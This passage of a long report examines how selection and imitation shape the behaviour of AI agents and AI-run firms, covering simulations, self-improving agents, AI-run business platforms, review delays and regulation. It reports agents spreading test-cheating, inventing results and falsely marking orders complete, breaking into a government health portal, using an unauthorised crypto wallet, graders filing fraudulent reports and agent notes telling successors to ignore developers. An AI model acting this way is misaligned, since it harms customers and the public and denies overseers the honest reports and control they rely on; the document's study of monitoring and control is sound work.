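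Later studies disagree about which strategies selection favors. *Evolutionary Dynamics of Cooperation in Next-Generation LLM Agent Systems* (Zúñiga Bolívar, 2026) tested newer models in the prisoner's dilemma, a two-player game in which each player gains by exploiting the other but both do better if they cooperate. Each model wrote aggressive, cooperative and neutral strategies. A simulation then let successful types replace others in a population of 12 until only one type was left. When the three types started equally common, the cooperative type took over most often in 10 of 12 combinations of model and prompt.

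When eight of the 12 agents started out aggressive and a tenth of all moves were random errors, however, aggressive agents took over in 52% to 77% of runs, depending on the model and prompt. Without selection, they would have taken over in 67%, so selection did little to remove aggression that was already common.

Willis, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents*, found a worse outcome in a simulation of 512 users. Each user had an AI assistant with either a selfish or a public-spirited attitude, and users tended to copy the model and attitude of others who did better. When the assistants played in large groups, selfishness became dominant and everyone ended up with little. One possible reason is that players in a large anonymous group cannot reward or punish one another individually. Zúñiga Bolívar leaves open whether the conflicting results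 come from population size or from how successful behavior spreads. Willis and colleagues stress that their simulation is meant to find out where selection leads, not to predict how long it would take in practice.

### Agents that rewrite their own code

The Darwin Gödel Machine (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025), mentioned earlier for an agent that cheated on its evaluation, combines selection with guided variation more thoroughly. It starts with a single coding agent, a language model with a few software tools. In each iteration, the system picks a parent from an archive of earlier agents, favoring those with high scores and few offspring. The parent examines the log of its own test results, proposes an improvement and writes it into a copy of its code, leaving the underlying model unchanged. The system then gives the copy a coding test and adds it to the archive if it still works.

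After 80 iterations, the best agent solved 50% of the tasks on SWE-bench, a test of repairing existing software, up from 20% for the first agent. On Polyglot, which covers several programming languages, the score rose from 14.2% to 30.7%. The archive started with one agent, could grow to at most 81 and never discarded a working one, so the run contained at most ln 81, or 4.4, effective generations. Zhang and colleagues report that a run on SWE-bench took about two weeks and incurred significant model fees. Two iterations ran in parallel, so each took around eight hours.

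Two further experiments tested which parts of the process mattered. In one, the original agent made all the changes, rather than the improved agents, and progress soon slowed. In the other, the system kept only the latest agent, and progress was also worse because one bad change harmed every agent that came after it. The line that led to the best agent on SWE-bench included two steps at which the score fell, so a rule of copying only the highest-scoring agent could have missed it.

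*Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (Srikanth, Zhao and colleagues, September 2026) describes a faster successor, AIDE², which improves an agent that does AI research. The system proposed 99 rewrites in eight days, or about one every two hours. It tested each rewrite on a set of research tasks and kept only those that beat the current best version. Seven did, raising the score from 0.703 to 0.778. A comparable agent that people had developed over two years scored 0.749.

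AIDE²'s seven accepted rewrites form a line of seven generations, and the other 92 proposals left no descendants. Directed search needed a similarly small number of generations in the simulations in *Adapting the Process of Adaptation*. Every step in those simulations went in the right direction, whereas AIDE² tested about 14 rewrites for each one it kept. Two other runs kept only two and four rewrites, so the pace can vary a lot even when the procedure is the same.

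Testing the rewrites cost more than proposing them. The scores were also noisy, so the system could accept a rewrite that was no better than its parent. Srikanth and colleagues give no total cost but describe further repetitions as prohibitively expensive. This suggests that an owner could design new versions of an AI-run firm much faster than anyone could find out which are better.

If improved agents were also better at improving agents, progress would speed up. Srikanth and colleagues tested this by letting an agent from the middle of the run make the later changes. It did about as well as the human-designed agent that normally made them, with average final scores of 0.780 and 0.782. *Hyperagents* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) extended the Darwin Gödel Machine so that agents can also rewrite the procedure they use to improve themselves. Some improvements to that procedure carried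 over from one kind of task to another, but the experiments did not establish that improvements speed up further progress.

People still chose the tasks, wrote the scoring rules and, in the main experiments, fixed the rule for choosing parents. AIDE² also hid its selection scores from the agents it was testing. About a quarter of the rejected rewrites that received a score had beaten the current version on the results agents could see but not on the hidden ones, so an owner who relied on the visible results would have kept those rewrites.

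Traits that selection does not target can also improve. Srikanth and colleagues measured how often agents wrote code that ran fast on an isolated test but lost most of that speed, or crashed, in real use. The frequency of this behavior fell from 55% to 32% over the run, even though selection had not targeted it. In the arithmetic market that charged for length, the trait that nobody priced got much worse. So knowing what an owner selects for is not enough to predict how the rest of a firm's behavior will change.

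### Cheating without any turnover

In all of these experiments except the one in which simulated users imitated others, new agents or new versions replaced old ones or joined them. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) studied agents that influenced one another while their models and instructions stayed fixed. Each agent received a programming problem with one faulty test that correct code could not pass. Vaid instructed the agents not to write code just to get past a test, and to report any problem they could not solve as specified.

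When agents worked alone, 7% cheated. In teams, agents could read a shared record of their teammates' code, with a label showing whether the system had accepted it. Of the agents who saw an accepted cheat, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those who saw only honest work. Vaid also planted one cheater in each network of 256 agents, where each agent saw the code of six neighbors without labels. When honest agents posted no warnings, 11% of the agents cheated in the next round and 30% three rounds later.

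This happened without any agent closing or founding another, so the number of effective generations was zero. A population of AI-run firms that read one another's records could change in the same way between two reviews without any firm opening or closing, and a regulator who monitored only those events would see nothing unusual.

Cheating spread even when it was caught. An AI reviewer approved only one of 172 cheats, but 34% of the agents who then saw the cheat in the record, almost always marked as rejected, also cheated. Adding a note to the record that an audit had reversed a cheat's acceptance reduced the share of agents who copied it from 96% to 68%. A correction may therefore need to remove the bad example from whatever the agents read before selection or imitation stops.

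The effect had limits. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated and reported the faulty test in all 84 cases in which it saw an accepted cheat. When the networks moved on to a second problem, all 3,055 agents followed the rule. The habit also depended on memory. Of the agents that saw an accepted cheat and continued in the same conversation, 70% cheated on a new problem, compared with 32% of agents that had not seen one. When new agents took over with only written notes, the rates were 39% and 32%. Frequent turnover might therefore reduce cheating, because a new agent without its predecessor's full history may not pick up its bad habits.

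### Small populations and simple tasks

The experiments in which agents went bankrupt or only the richer half survived used 12 or 20 agents, and chance matters a great deal in such small groups. When agents left at random in the arithmetic experiment, two-thirds of the founding families died out even though they had no disadvantage. In a larger population, luck would matter less and owners would have more variants to choose from, but a new trait would need more generations to spread.

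The tasks were also unusually easy to score. An answer to an arithmetic problem can be checked immediately, so a selection round could be as short as one question. Software tests took hours in the runs with self-improving agents, and a business may need weeks or months before its results reflect the quality of its work. The number of generations in these experiments may therefore be more informative about AI-run firms than how long the experiments took.

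None of the agents had real customers. In the market that charged for length, agents earned 100 units for an answer even if it was wrong, and accuracy fell to 10% because nobody refused to pay. Pilgrim and colleagues acknowledge that poor performers seem less likely to succeed where somebody checks the work, but add that in some fields people can't or don't check it. Selection for cheap but useless work is more of a danger in those fields than in ones where customers quickly notice errors.

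The agents had no contracts or assets either. A bankrupt agent left no debts, and its replacement immediately received 1,000 units and a full share of the work. The owner of an AI-run firm would have to find money and customers for each new copy and settle the old one's obligations. Copying was also more complete than it would be for a firm, because everything that distinguished one arithmetic agent from another was in its instructions. Selection would change behavior more slowly among firms whose success depends on reputation or contracts.

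## What AI-run businesses have shown so far

In the spring of 2026, users of two online platforms, Polsia and NanoCorp, created more than 130,000 AI-run businesses within about three months. Few of these businesses seem to have earned anything, and most soon became inactive. Turnover was very fast, but Polsia and NanoCorp describe each business as starting from an idea rather than as a copy of a successful one. The businesses on each platform may therefore not have gone through even one generation of descent.

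### Businesses founded from a prompt

NanoCorp lets anyone found a business by typing a single prompt. An agent then tries to maximize revenue and avoid bankruptcy without human intervention, according to *NanoCorp*, a profile on the website of its investor, Y Combinator. NanoCorp announced on the forum Hacker News that it had launched on March 7 and that users had since created more than 15,000 businesses. If that took two months, users founded about 250 a day. By April 29 the platform was earning at a rate of $924,000 a year, while its most successful user had earned just over $1,200 in total. NanoCorp is the only source for these numbers, and it did not report how many of the businesses were still operating.

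Polsia reported more than 500 businesses when it launched on February 24, according to Product Hunt's *Polsia* (2026). By May 22 users had created 118,683, of which 7,437 (6.3%) were active, according to *$30M for AISLOP* (2026), an anonymous and openly hostile audit that drew on Polsia's public data feed. These totals imply about 1,360 new businesses a day over 87 days, more than a third of the roughly 3,600 establishments that US employers opened each day in early 2026. Bloomberg Adria's *Jedan zaposleni, 250 miliona dolara i problem koji tek dolazi* (2026) reports that Polsia raised $30 million at a valuation of $250 million while its founder was the only employee.

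Polsia's own account comes mostly from an AI agent. In *How a Solo Founder Cloned Himself With AI*, the newsletter writer henrythe9th asked the founder for an interview, and he referred the writer to the agent that manages his inbox. The agent reported 5,943 active businesses earlier in the spring, which fits the critics' count. But it put second-month retention at 85%, while about 48% of paying customers left every month, according to the audit. The agent's figure may include people who were not paying.

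### How many of them ever operated

The audit calls the inactive 94% "dead", but many of them probably never began to operate. Polsia charges $50 a month, and its subscription revenue in May was about $386,000 a month, which implies about 7,700 subscriptions. That is close to the number of active businesses, so "active" probably means that an owner was still paying. If the number of active businesses grew steadily and 48% of paying owners left each month, only about 14,000 of the 118,683 businesses ever had a paying owner. That share, 12%, is close to the 10% of people who signed up and went on to pay, as reported by Polsia's agent. Most of the other businesses resemble the US business applications that never lead to an operating firm.

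The number of effective generations on Polsia depends heavily on which businesses we include. The table assumes that 500 businesses were active at launch.

| Foundings counted | Number, February 24 to May 22 | Effective generations |
|---|---|---|
| Every business created | 118,000 | 46 |
| Businesses that ever had a paying owner | About 14,000 | 4.6 |
| Copies of a successful business | None reported | 0 |

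The middle row gives the most reasonable measure of turnover. Of its 4.6 generations, 2.7 come from Polsia's rapid growth after launch. If the platform had stayed the same size and lost customers at the same rate, it would have gone through about 7.8 effective generations a year, nearly 60 times as many as US workplaces.

However, these closures are little evidence of how the businesses did in a market. The audit found that all 16 businesses Polsia presented as examples reported zero revenue, and that five of the newest had no way to accept a payment. Payments through users' businesses came to about $30,000 a month across the platform. That is $4 a month per active business, or $20 if the $30,000 includes only Polsia's 20% share of sales.

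With so little revenue, a business survived mainly because its owner kept paying for it. According to henrythe9th, owners mostly left because they had expected to do no work, or because nobody wanted what they were selling. The agents email each owner a nightly report on what they did and plan to do next. A business that earns nothing could therefore outlast a better one if its reports are more encouraging. If people then copied the survivors, selection would favor encouraging reports.

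### New ideas instead of copies

A new Polsia user describes an idea or presses a "Surprise Me" button, and the system researches the user and suggests a business to suit them. Some users may imitate a business they have seen, but neither option starts with a successful firm's instructions and records.

A Hacker News reader asked NanoCorp why it didn't run a thousand businesses of its own if they were so good. NanoCorp answered that its own businesses made money, but less than some of its users' businesses did. It said it did not have the best ideas and could not give each business as much attention as a founder would. The reader's question is a new version of Branwen's, which asks why excellent companies don't clone themselves. NanoCorp can copy its software perfectly, but by its own account the software is not what makes a business succeed.

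All businesses on a platform like Polsia share the same agents. When the company improves those agents, thousands of businesses change at once. This central redesign should not count as a generation, because none of the businesses has produced offspring.

Methods also spread between existing businesses. Polsia's agents save what they learn to a shared memory. One agent that sends sales emails found that emojis in the subject line brought more replies, and it saved this finding for the email agents of every other business. A misleading subject line that brought more replies could spread the same way, without any new generation of firms, as with the cheating in Vaid's networks.

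Tools for copying whole companies exist, including Paperclip and Fusion. Fusion's developers advertise 16 ready-made teams of agents that a user can import with one command. But a template can become popular even if no company built on it has made a sale, and popularity rather than sales would then determine which templates multiply.

The clearest case of an AI-run business opening branches comes from Andon Labs, a start-up that tests AI agents by letting them run real businesses. Its first was a small shop in the San Francisco office of Anthropic, the company that develops Claude. Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) reports that the shop later added vending machines in New York and London because employees there felt left out. At the time, the shop could not reliably make a profit on even its most popular items. The branches were a second generation of a sort, but people had not chosen the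 shop for expansion because of its results.

Andon Labs later opened a store in San Francisco and a café in Stockholm. If we count the store as the offspring of the vending business, the generation time was about a year. Y Combinator's *Andon Labs* describes the company's purpose as repeatedly launching and scaling such ventures, and lists a team of eight. The company redesigns each venture for a new trade, so this lineage relies much more on guided variation than on copying.

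### Businesses that ran for months

The single businesses have produced far fewer new firms than the platforms have, but their histories show how long it takes to learn whether an AI-run business works.

The office shop was already operating in March 2025. Claude chose the stock, set prices and dealt with customers, most of whom were Anthropic employees. The shop lost money at first. Anthropic reported that Claude sold metal cubes for less than they had cost and let customers talk it into discounts. After one employee questioned the discounts, Claude said it would end them, then offered them again within days. By December 2025, the shop rarely had a losing week. Lukas Petersson, co-founder of Andon Labs, said the shop was doing well after six months (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Anthropic’s office launched an AI-run vending machine*).

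People brought about much of that improvement by switching to newer versions of Claude, adding tools for tracking customers and costs, and instructing the agent to check prices and delivery times before making an offer. Anthropic considers this last change one of the most effective. They also made a second agent chief executive, which helped little. The new agent reduced discounts by about 80% but tripled refunds, and it approved requests for lenient treatment about eight times as often as it refused them. Meanwhile, customers had grown tired of haggling. Because these changes overlapped, nobody can tell how much each contributed.

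An AI-run firm can pass a long test with friendly customers and still fail quickly with others. When Anthropic put the agent in the newsroom of the *Wall Street Journal*, reporters persuaded it to give away its entire inventory, and the business went bankrupt, according to Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026).

Andon Market, the San Francisco store, shows that early results can mislead. In April 2026 Andon Labs gave an agent called Luna $100,000 and told it to make a profit. Thirteen days after the start, Luna reported in *On Running a Real Business* that revenue was growing, but added that novelty brings people in only once. By mid-September $60,000 was left. At that rate the money would run out in spring 2027, about a year after the store opened. An owner who judged stores after two weeks might have copied this one. Andon Labs says it will still take time to find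 out whether the store can make a profit, which is why it signed a three-year lease, according to the Shop! Association.

The journalist Evan Ratliff founded HurumoAI to test how well AI agents could run a start-up. He shared the job of chief executive with an agent, and other agents led sales, technology and personnel. Rock-Torcivia (2026), in *A journalist created a startup run almost entirely by AI agents*, reports that they produced a working prototype within three months. Their app browses the web on behalf of people who want to procrastinate. By May 2026 it had some users but had earned nothing.

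Skyfall AI, a San Francisco start-up, buys existing businesses instead of founding them. In July 2026 it announced a plan to buy a small online business and double its revenue within six months. In November, Stanciuc (2026) reported the first results in *Skyfall AI launches Steve-001 to run 3 businesses it acquired*. One business's monthly revenue had risen by 127.7%, another's was about 3% lower than when Skyfall bought it, and the third business was too new to judge. Skyfall supplied these figures, and three businesses are too few to separate good management from luck.

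| Business | Time observed | Result | Who decided what happened next |
|---|---|---|---|
| Office vending shop | Six to nine months before losses became rare | Mostly profitable weeks by December 2025 | Anthropic and Andon Labs, who redesigned and expanded it |
| Andon Market | Five months | $40,000 of $100,000 gone | Andon Labs, which continued |
| HurumoAI | Three months to a prototype | No revenue by May 2026 | Ratliff, who continued |
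| Skyfall's three businesses | Less than four months since the plan | One well up, one slightly down, one too new | Skyfall, which continued |

Only the newsroom experiment was closed because of poor results, when its money ran out. The owners were running experiments, so a failing business was still useful to them. Investors who wanted a return would probably have closed some of these businesses sooner, so turnover might be faster in an ordinary market.

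### How much people still decide

Petersson told *Fortune* that agents were running the ventures without a single human decision-maker, Lichtenberg reports. But a reporter who visited Andon Market in September, quoted by Slashdot, found that people still had to approve Luna's decisions. In the vending shop, the agent had to check with a person before buying anything.

People were involved at nearly every step when Luna dismissed an employee in August. *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker* (Stan, 2026) reports that the employee had been late for 17 of 23 shifts. Luna had written an attendance policy months earlier but had lost track of it. Andon Labs told Luna to look up the policy and consider whether the employee was still suitable. Luna then recommended dismissal, and people at the lab reviewed the recommendation and carried it out. Petersson said that a human boss would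 probably have acted much sooner. AI managers may take months to make decisions like this one, even if they can answer emails in seconds.

Skyfall's agents made a larger change on their own after two of them kept passing the same task back and forth. The system eventually rewrote its rules so that a coordinating agent would settle such disputes. But a human owner still sets the direction of each business and approves the most important decisions, as Skyfall AI acknowledges.

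Polsia's founder estimates that agents do about 80% of the work, while the owner supplies the strategy and decides on changes of direction. The hostile audit found that code Polsia had left publicly accessible included a system for people to grade the agents' work and administrator controls that can halt or override any business. These controls suggest that one operator could stop thousands of AI-run firms much faster than a regulator could reach thousands of separate owners, though they don't prove that staff routinely intervene.

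### Accounts, customers and false reports

Agents could build products quickly, but they had trouble getting anyone to see or buy them. *781 Cycles. $0 Revenue* (2026) describes the most extreme example, an anonymous project whose 14 agents went through 781 work cycles and built more than 13 products without attracting a single user. Search engines, social networks and app stores required a verified identity, a phone number or an established account, and registering a domain required a person's payment details. The project was testing whether an *anonymous* AI company could earn money, so it ruled out using a person's identity to meet these requirements. All 781 cycles took place within one company, so they don't count as generations of firms.

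HurumoAI met the same obstacle on LinkedIn. The site quickly banned most of the company's agents, and later banned the one serving as joint chief executive, after it had made more than 300 connections. Polsia avoids some of these problems by giving each business its own email address, payment account and advertising account. Identity checks may also become easier for agents to pass. A reader of the interview with Polsia's agent mentioned that the internet company Cloudflare had begun letting agents sign up for its services directly.

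Finding customers takes longer than opening accounts. NanoCorp's users had already created 15,000 businesses when the company announced it would add an agent to run advertisements and social media. A clerk at Andon Market told a reporter that two customers had come in during the first hour of his shift and neither had bought anything. Skyfall's businesses came with customers, which may be partly why Skyfall could report results so soon. An owner who wanted many rounds of selection would have to find new customers for every copy of a business or divide the existing customers among the copies.

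Physical goods add further delays, because a café has to use up or throw away what it has bought, while a software firm can undo a bad change in minutes. Willison (2026), in *Our AI started a cafe in Stockholm*, quotes Andon Labs' account of an agent that ordered 120 eggs for a café without a stove. When staff pointed this out, it suggested a high-speed oven, in which the eggs would probably have exploded.

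Even when a business has run for long enough, its agents may misreport the results. One HurumoAI agent reported a 40% improvement in the app's performance on phones, although no development work had been done. Such inventions entered the agents' memory, and the agents later repeated them as facts. Ratliff estimated that about 10% of what the agents told him was made up. The vending agent directed customers to a payment account that did not exist. In a later demonstration for *Fortune*, another Andon Labs agent recorded orders as complete without placing them, then bought everything the night before the event.

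An owner who selected firms by their agents' own reports would favor agents that invent good news. Bank balances and confirmed deliveries are safer measures, but somebody has to collect them. Ratliff found that being the only human executive meant more work, because he constantly had to check whether the agents' work was real.

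## How long a transition might last and how quickly people can step in

Published views on how long AI would take to go from running some firms to running most economic activity range from about three years to several decades. People can usually step in sooner than that, but not always within weeks. An OpenAI agent broke into an Australian government health portal in June 2026, and the prime minister's office didn't hear about it until three months later.

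### How long firms might take to change

Many AI forecasts give a date by which AI will be able to do something. Such a date may indicate when the transition could begin, but not how long it would last. Even if AI could run any business from January 2028, owners would still have to trust it to do so, and courts would have to decide who is liable for its mistakes.

One of the fastest detailed scenarios is AI 2027, published in April 2025 by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. In it, AI outperforms the best human programmers in March 2027 and becomes superintelligent around the end of that year. Factories run by AI and robots fill special economic zones from 2028 and have outgrown them by 2030. The economic change therefore comes two to three years after superintelligence. Even if superintelligence came much later than in the scenario, that gap could stay the same.

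William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse of Forethought, a think tank, argued in 2025 that AI could compress a century of technological progress into less than a decade. The transition would be equally short only if firms kept up with the technology.

In their 2025 essay AI as Normal Technology, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect AI's economic effects to take decades, because organizations and rules change more slowly than inventions. They cite electricity as one precedent. It did little for productivity until about 40 years after the first central power station opened, since factory owners had to redesign their buildings and routines.

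The economist Daron Acemoglu was even more cautious in a 2025 paper, estimating that AI would affect only about 4.6% of the economy's tasks within ten years. He multiplied the share of tasks that AI could help with, about 20%, by the share of those that would be worth automating within a decade, 23%. Both inputs came from studies of much weaker systems than today's, so the estimate is probably too low, but his distinction between what AI can do and what is worth automating still applies.

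Business turnover offers a rough check on these views. Suppose that every new US workplace were AI-run from now on, no existing workplace switched, and workplaces opened and closed at the recent rate of 13.6% a year. After *t* years, the AI-run share would be

$$1 - e^{-0.136\,t}$$

which reaches half after 5.1 years. Weighted by jobs, where only 2.9% are in new workplaces each year, it would take 24 years. The second figure is too high, because new workplaces that survive tend to grow. Still, a three-year transition could not come from new firms alone at today's turnover. Owners would have to found and close firms faster, or existing firms would have to hand their management to AI, as happened at the businesses that Skyfall AI bought.

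When an existing firm switches to AI management, nobody founds or copies a firm, so the switch doesn't add a generation. A transition made up mostly of such switches could last three years and include hardly any generations of AI-run firms. The length of the transition therefore sets only an upper limit on the number of generations.

### Scheduled reviews

Auditors check the accounts of most large companies once a year, and public companies usually report their results every three or six months. Regulators may look less often, and may never inspect a small online shop. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 requires the US Securities and Exchange Commission to review each listed company's filings at least once every three years. US law requires regulators to examine most banks on site every 12 months, or every 18 months for smaller banks in good condition.

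The review interval is only one part of the delay before a correction. If a problem can arise at any time, the average delay is

$$I\left(\frac{1}{p} - \frac{1}{2}\right) + c$$

where *I* is the review interval, *p* is the chance that a review catches the problem, and *c* is the time from detection to correction. With a yearly audit that always catches the problem and three months to correct it, the average delay is nine months. If the audit catches the problem only half of the time, the average rises to 21 months.

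More frequent reviews help only until the correction itself takes up most of the delay. If reviewers checked every week instead of every year and still caught the problem half the time, the average delay would fall from 21 months to just over three. Checking every hour would then save less than two more weeks.

### Three months from breach to prime minister

Incidents can also come to light between scheduled reviews. Gibson (2026), in *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches*, describes a 2026 case in which OpenAI asked an experimental model to research government spending on medicines for skin conditions in Victoria. The model had trouble finding the figures and broke into a statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance system. OpenAI found no evidence that the model had reached anyone's medical records.

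Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs what followed from emails and text messages that the government released in November.

| Date in 2026 | Event | Days since the breach |
|---|---|---|
| June 19 | The agent breaks into the portal | 0 |
| August 12 | OpenAI's security team has recorded the incident by this date | 54 |
| September 10 | OpenAI emails Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare | 83 |
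| September 11 | The agency's security team sees the email | 84 |
| September 15 | The agency confirms the vulnerability | 88 |
| September 19 | The prime minister's office and national cybersecurity officials have been told | 92 |

More than half of the 92 days passed before OpenAI recorded the breach. It found the breach only because a separate incident in July had led it to search billions of earlier runs. OpenAI then took another 29 days to notify the agency, and wrote to an inbox meant for tip-offs from the public. It later apologized and acknowledged in *How we will do better for Australia* (2026) that it should have responded better.

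The government accounted for only nine of the 92 days, so faster officials could have shortened the total by at most a tenth. A population of AI-run firms replaced every week would have gone through 13 effective generations in those 92 days.

Similar delays occurred in other cases. *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (Forlini, 2026) reports that OpenAI had published 19 cases of agents misbehaving by mid-October. Most were from May or June, but OpenAI discovered or disclosed them only months later. On June 26, one model found a cryptocurrency wallet that the testers had not given it and used the money to complete a task. OpenAI found out in September.

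Conspicuous incidents can come to light sooner. In the July incident, an OpenAI agent attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. According to a Reuters report summarized in *OpenAI's rogue agent went on a hacking spree that lasted days* (Moon, 2026), the agent had been free for a week before OpenAI noticed.

*OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents* (Fried and Sabin, 2026) reports that OpenAI has since set itself deadlines, aiming to publish simple cases within six business days and cases that need a minor investigation within 12. Complex cases involving outsiders will take longer, and the Medicare breach would presumably have been one of them. The deadlines also can't shorten the time before anyone notices an incident, which was the longest part of the Medicare delay. But disclosure can be fast, as an incident from October 6 was among the 19 published cases ten days later.

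### Years to change the law

Some corrections require a new law, which takes much longer. The European Commission proposed the AI Act, the EU's main AI law, in 2021. The EU published the final law in July 2024, and it will take full effect in 2028, according to the European Parliament's briefing *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026).

The EU has also postponed some of the most relevant duties, which require providers of high-risk AI systems to manage risks and make human oversight possible. These duties were due to apply in August 2026 to systems in eight listed areas, including hiring and credit scoring, but in June 2026 the European Parliament adopted an amendment that delayed them. Mills (2026), in *EU AI Act Deadlines Extended to December 2027*, reports that the new deadlines are December 2, 2027, for the listed areas and August 2028 for other high-risk systems. So these duties will first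 apply more than three years after the EU published the law.

The legal scholar Vera Lúcia Raposo considers the AI Act too demanding. In *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (2026), she argues that the amendment did little to fix this and mainly bought the EU more time. If lawmakers return to the same dispute before the new deadlines, they could postpone the duties again.

Australia may move faster. According to Information Age, the Medicare breach gave the government another reason to introduce a dedicated AI safety law in 2027, though such a law would still have to pass and take effect.

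The review interval is as long as the time needed to pass a new law only for behavior that existing law does not cover or that no authority has the power to stop. Fraud is already illegal, so a prosecutor can act against an AI-run firm that cheats its customers. The EU's rule that people must be told when they are dealing with an AI system also took effect on schedule, in August 2026.

### Monitors and evaluators on the inside

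Software can check every action of an AI agent as it happens, leaving almost no delay between action and review. After the incidents of 2026, OpenAI extended its monitoring to all its evaluations and all reinforcement learning, a kind of training that rewards a model for successful attempts. It also cut models off from the live internet during both.

The chance of catching a problem then matters more than the interval, and two of OpenAI's cases suggest that this chance can be low. In the first, described by Forlini, an agent bypassed a government website's access controls and downloaded 24 years of data on hospital beds. The AI model that graded its work marked some of the resulting answers correct and others incorrect. In the second, the October 6 incident, a grader itself tried to upload fraudulent reports about its findings.

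The formula for the average delay assumes that each review has an independent chance of catching the problem. But a review program with a blind spot misses the same kind of problem every time it runs, so the delay lasts until a person notices the blind spot.

A monitor that misses some cheating can also make cheating more common. The AI researcher Yoshua Bengio, whom Forlini quotes, argues that a scoring program rewards any cheating it fails to detect, which makes the model more likely to cheat again. An owner who used an automated score to choose which firms to copy would have the same problem.

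Agents may also pass on hidden instructions. Fried and Sabin report that one unreleased OpenAI model, when summarizing its earlier work, included directions to ignore developers' messages. OpenAI found 27 such summaries. If an AI-run firm's agents kept notes like these, a copy that included the notes could inherit the directions even after a reviewer had approved the firm's official instructions.

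Human evaluators who work inside an AI company can look for such blind spots without waiting for the company to report an incident. Anthropic and OpenAI both announced such arrangements in the fall of 2026. But these evaluators study the companies that develop AI models, not the thousands of businesses that use them. Similar evaluators at a platform such as Polsia, whose administrators can apparently halt any business on it, might get a harmful template stopped within hours.

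### The dispute over breeding and blind selection

How much these delays matter depends partly on who decides which AI systems survive between reviews. *PNAS*, the journal of the US National Academy of Sciences, published an exchange on that question in 2026.

Müller and colleagues published a paper on evolvable AI in April. According to the abstract in The Living Library's *Evolvable AI*, the term refers to AI systems whose components, learning rules and conditions of use can themselves evolve. They fear that such systems could go from controlled breeding to an uncontrolled ecosystem.

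They compare AI with farm animals to explain why breeding it might not remain safe. Breeders have selected animals and plants for traits such as milk yield, which don't affect people's control over their reproduction. AI developers select for intelligence, which could make AI systems better at deceiving people and escaping control. *AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge*, an announcement from Szathmáry's institute, the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, adds that any imperfect attempt to control copying favors the systems best able to evade it, as antibiotics favor resistant bacteria. The researchers therefore want complete, centralized human control over copying.

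Boudry replied with a commentary condensed from a longer essay, *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?* In the essay, Boudry argues that people still choose which AI systems survive, even when many people choose separately. Medieval farmers and dog breeders had no central program either, and their different preferences produced many kinds of dog. For decades, developers have selected chess programs for skill without making them harder to control. According to Boudry, a drive for dominance would have to be programmed or arise from "thousands of generations of blind selection", meaning selection not guided by anyone's preferences.

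He gives no calculation for this number. In a later essay, *What Does AI Want?*, Boudry writes that natural selection in the wild could produce AI systems with drives of their own after "millions of rounds". The thousandfold difference suggests that neither number is a precise threshold. Both also refer to building a new drive. Selection takes far longer to do that than to spread a trait that some firms already have, such as a tendency to mislead customers, which doesn't require any desire to dominate them.

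Müller and colleagues replied in July that breeding can fail too and that nobody should be confident about the timescale. They pointed to experiments in which AI systems had copied themselves without explicit prompting, or had broken into other computers to do so. They agreed that this was not yet evolution, but argued that it makes an uncontrolled ecosystem possible. Because the harm could be irreversible, they want regulators to act before the danger is certain.

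In response, Boudry pointed out that breeders judged dogs by outward traits for thousands of years without understanding the genetics. He also objected that excessive caution causes harm too, such as deaths from air pollution in countries that rejected nuclear power.

The two sides agree on more than their exchange might suggest. In *The Selfish Machine*, Boudry and the philosopher Simon Friederich accept that superintelligent AI systems reproducing without human supervision could pose a grave danger. Boudry thinks some AI systems will probably escape human control eventually, and he supports a ban on releasing self-replicating agents. He expects a long arms race to follow, like the one between computer viruses and antivirus software, rather than a catastrophe. The two sides mainly disagree about how closely the selection acting on today's AI systems resembles blind selection.

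### Choosing without checking

A regulator might examine an AI-run firm only once a year, but the firm could still depend on human choices every day. Customers decide whether to buy from it, its owner decides whether to copy it, and a lender decides whether to extend its credit. By Boudry's definition these people are breeders, so infrequent audits alone would not make selection blind.

But customers and lenders can only correct what they notice and care about. Customers may leave a shop that overcharges them, but they are unlikely to find out if it evades taxes. A lender may be satisfied with a firm that cheats its customers but pays its debts on time. In the experiment by Pilgrim and colleagues, charging for long answers had a similar side effect on accuracy.

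Boudry accepts that people may breed AI systems for harmful purposes, and compares this to tobacco companies designing addictive cigarettes. He attributes such harm to human intentions rather than to blind evolution. Intentions may matter for deciding who is to blame, but they don't change how fast a harmful trait spreads, so a reviewer who arrives after ten generations will find the same number of dishonest firms whether their owners wanted dishonesty or only profit.

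The argument from diversity is also weaker for firms than for dogs. Dog breeders wanted hunters, guards and companions, whereas most business owners want profit. If the same kind of deception is profitable in many markets, thousands of owners could select for it without coordinating.

Boudry also argues that deception is a disadvantage for AI systems, because developers retrain models that deceive people. This applies to deception that developers detect, but in OpenAI's cases months often passed before anyone noticed, and a grader sometimes accepted the results.

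Human choices could also lose influence as the transition proceeds. At first, most customers of AI-run firms would be people or businesses that people manage. Later, AI agents might do most of the buying and lending for other firms. An AI-run packaging supplier, for example, might sell only to AI-run shops and borrow from an AI-run bank. Shoppers would still affect its sales indirectly, but they would know nothing about how it operates. Reviews by people would then matter more, because people would make fewer of the daily decisions about which firms survive.

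### Thresholds that regulators could measure

A regulator who wanted to know whether a group of AI-run firms had moved from breeding toward an ecosystem would need something to measure. Rana and Singh propose that regulators ask not only how capable an AI system is, but whether it can become a lineage. They would assess five properties:

- whether it can copy itself or start new instances
- whether its instructions, memories, tools or code persist from one version to the next
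- whether it can vary them, for example by rewriting its instructions
- whether rewards, market success or survival favor some variants
- whether it can act on the outside world, for example through a web browser or rented computing power

A company run on Paperclip could have all five. Its instructions persist as text files that agents can edit, it can compete for customers online, and an agent with the right permissions could run the script that copies it. Such a company stays in the breeding category mainly because a person decides when to copy it and when to switch the copy on.

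Rana and Singh would turn that kind of decision into a firm limit. AI systems could not acquire cloud computing on their own or deploy themselves without supervision. Each variant would carry a digital signature that let someone revoke it, and developers would test in advance whether agents still accept shutdown in unfamiliar conditions.

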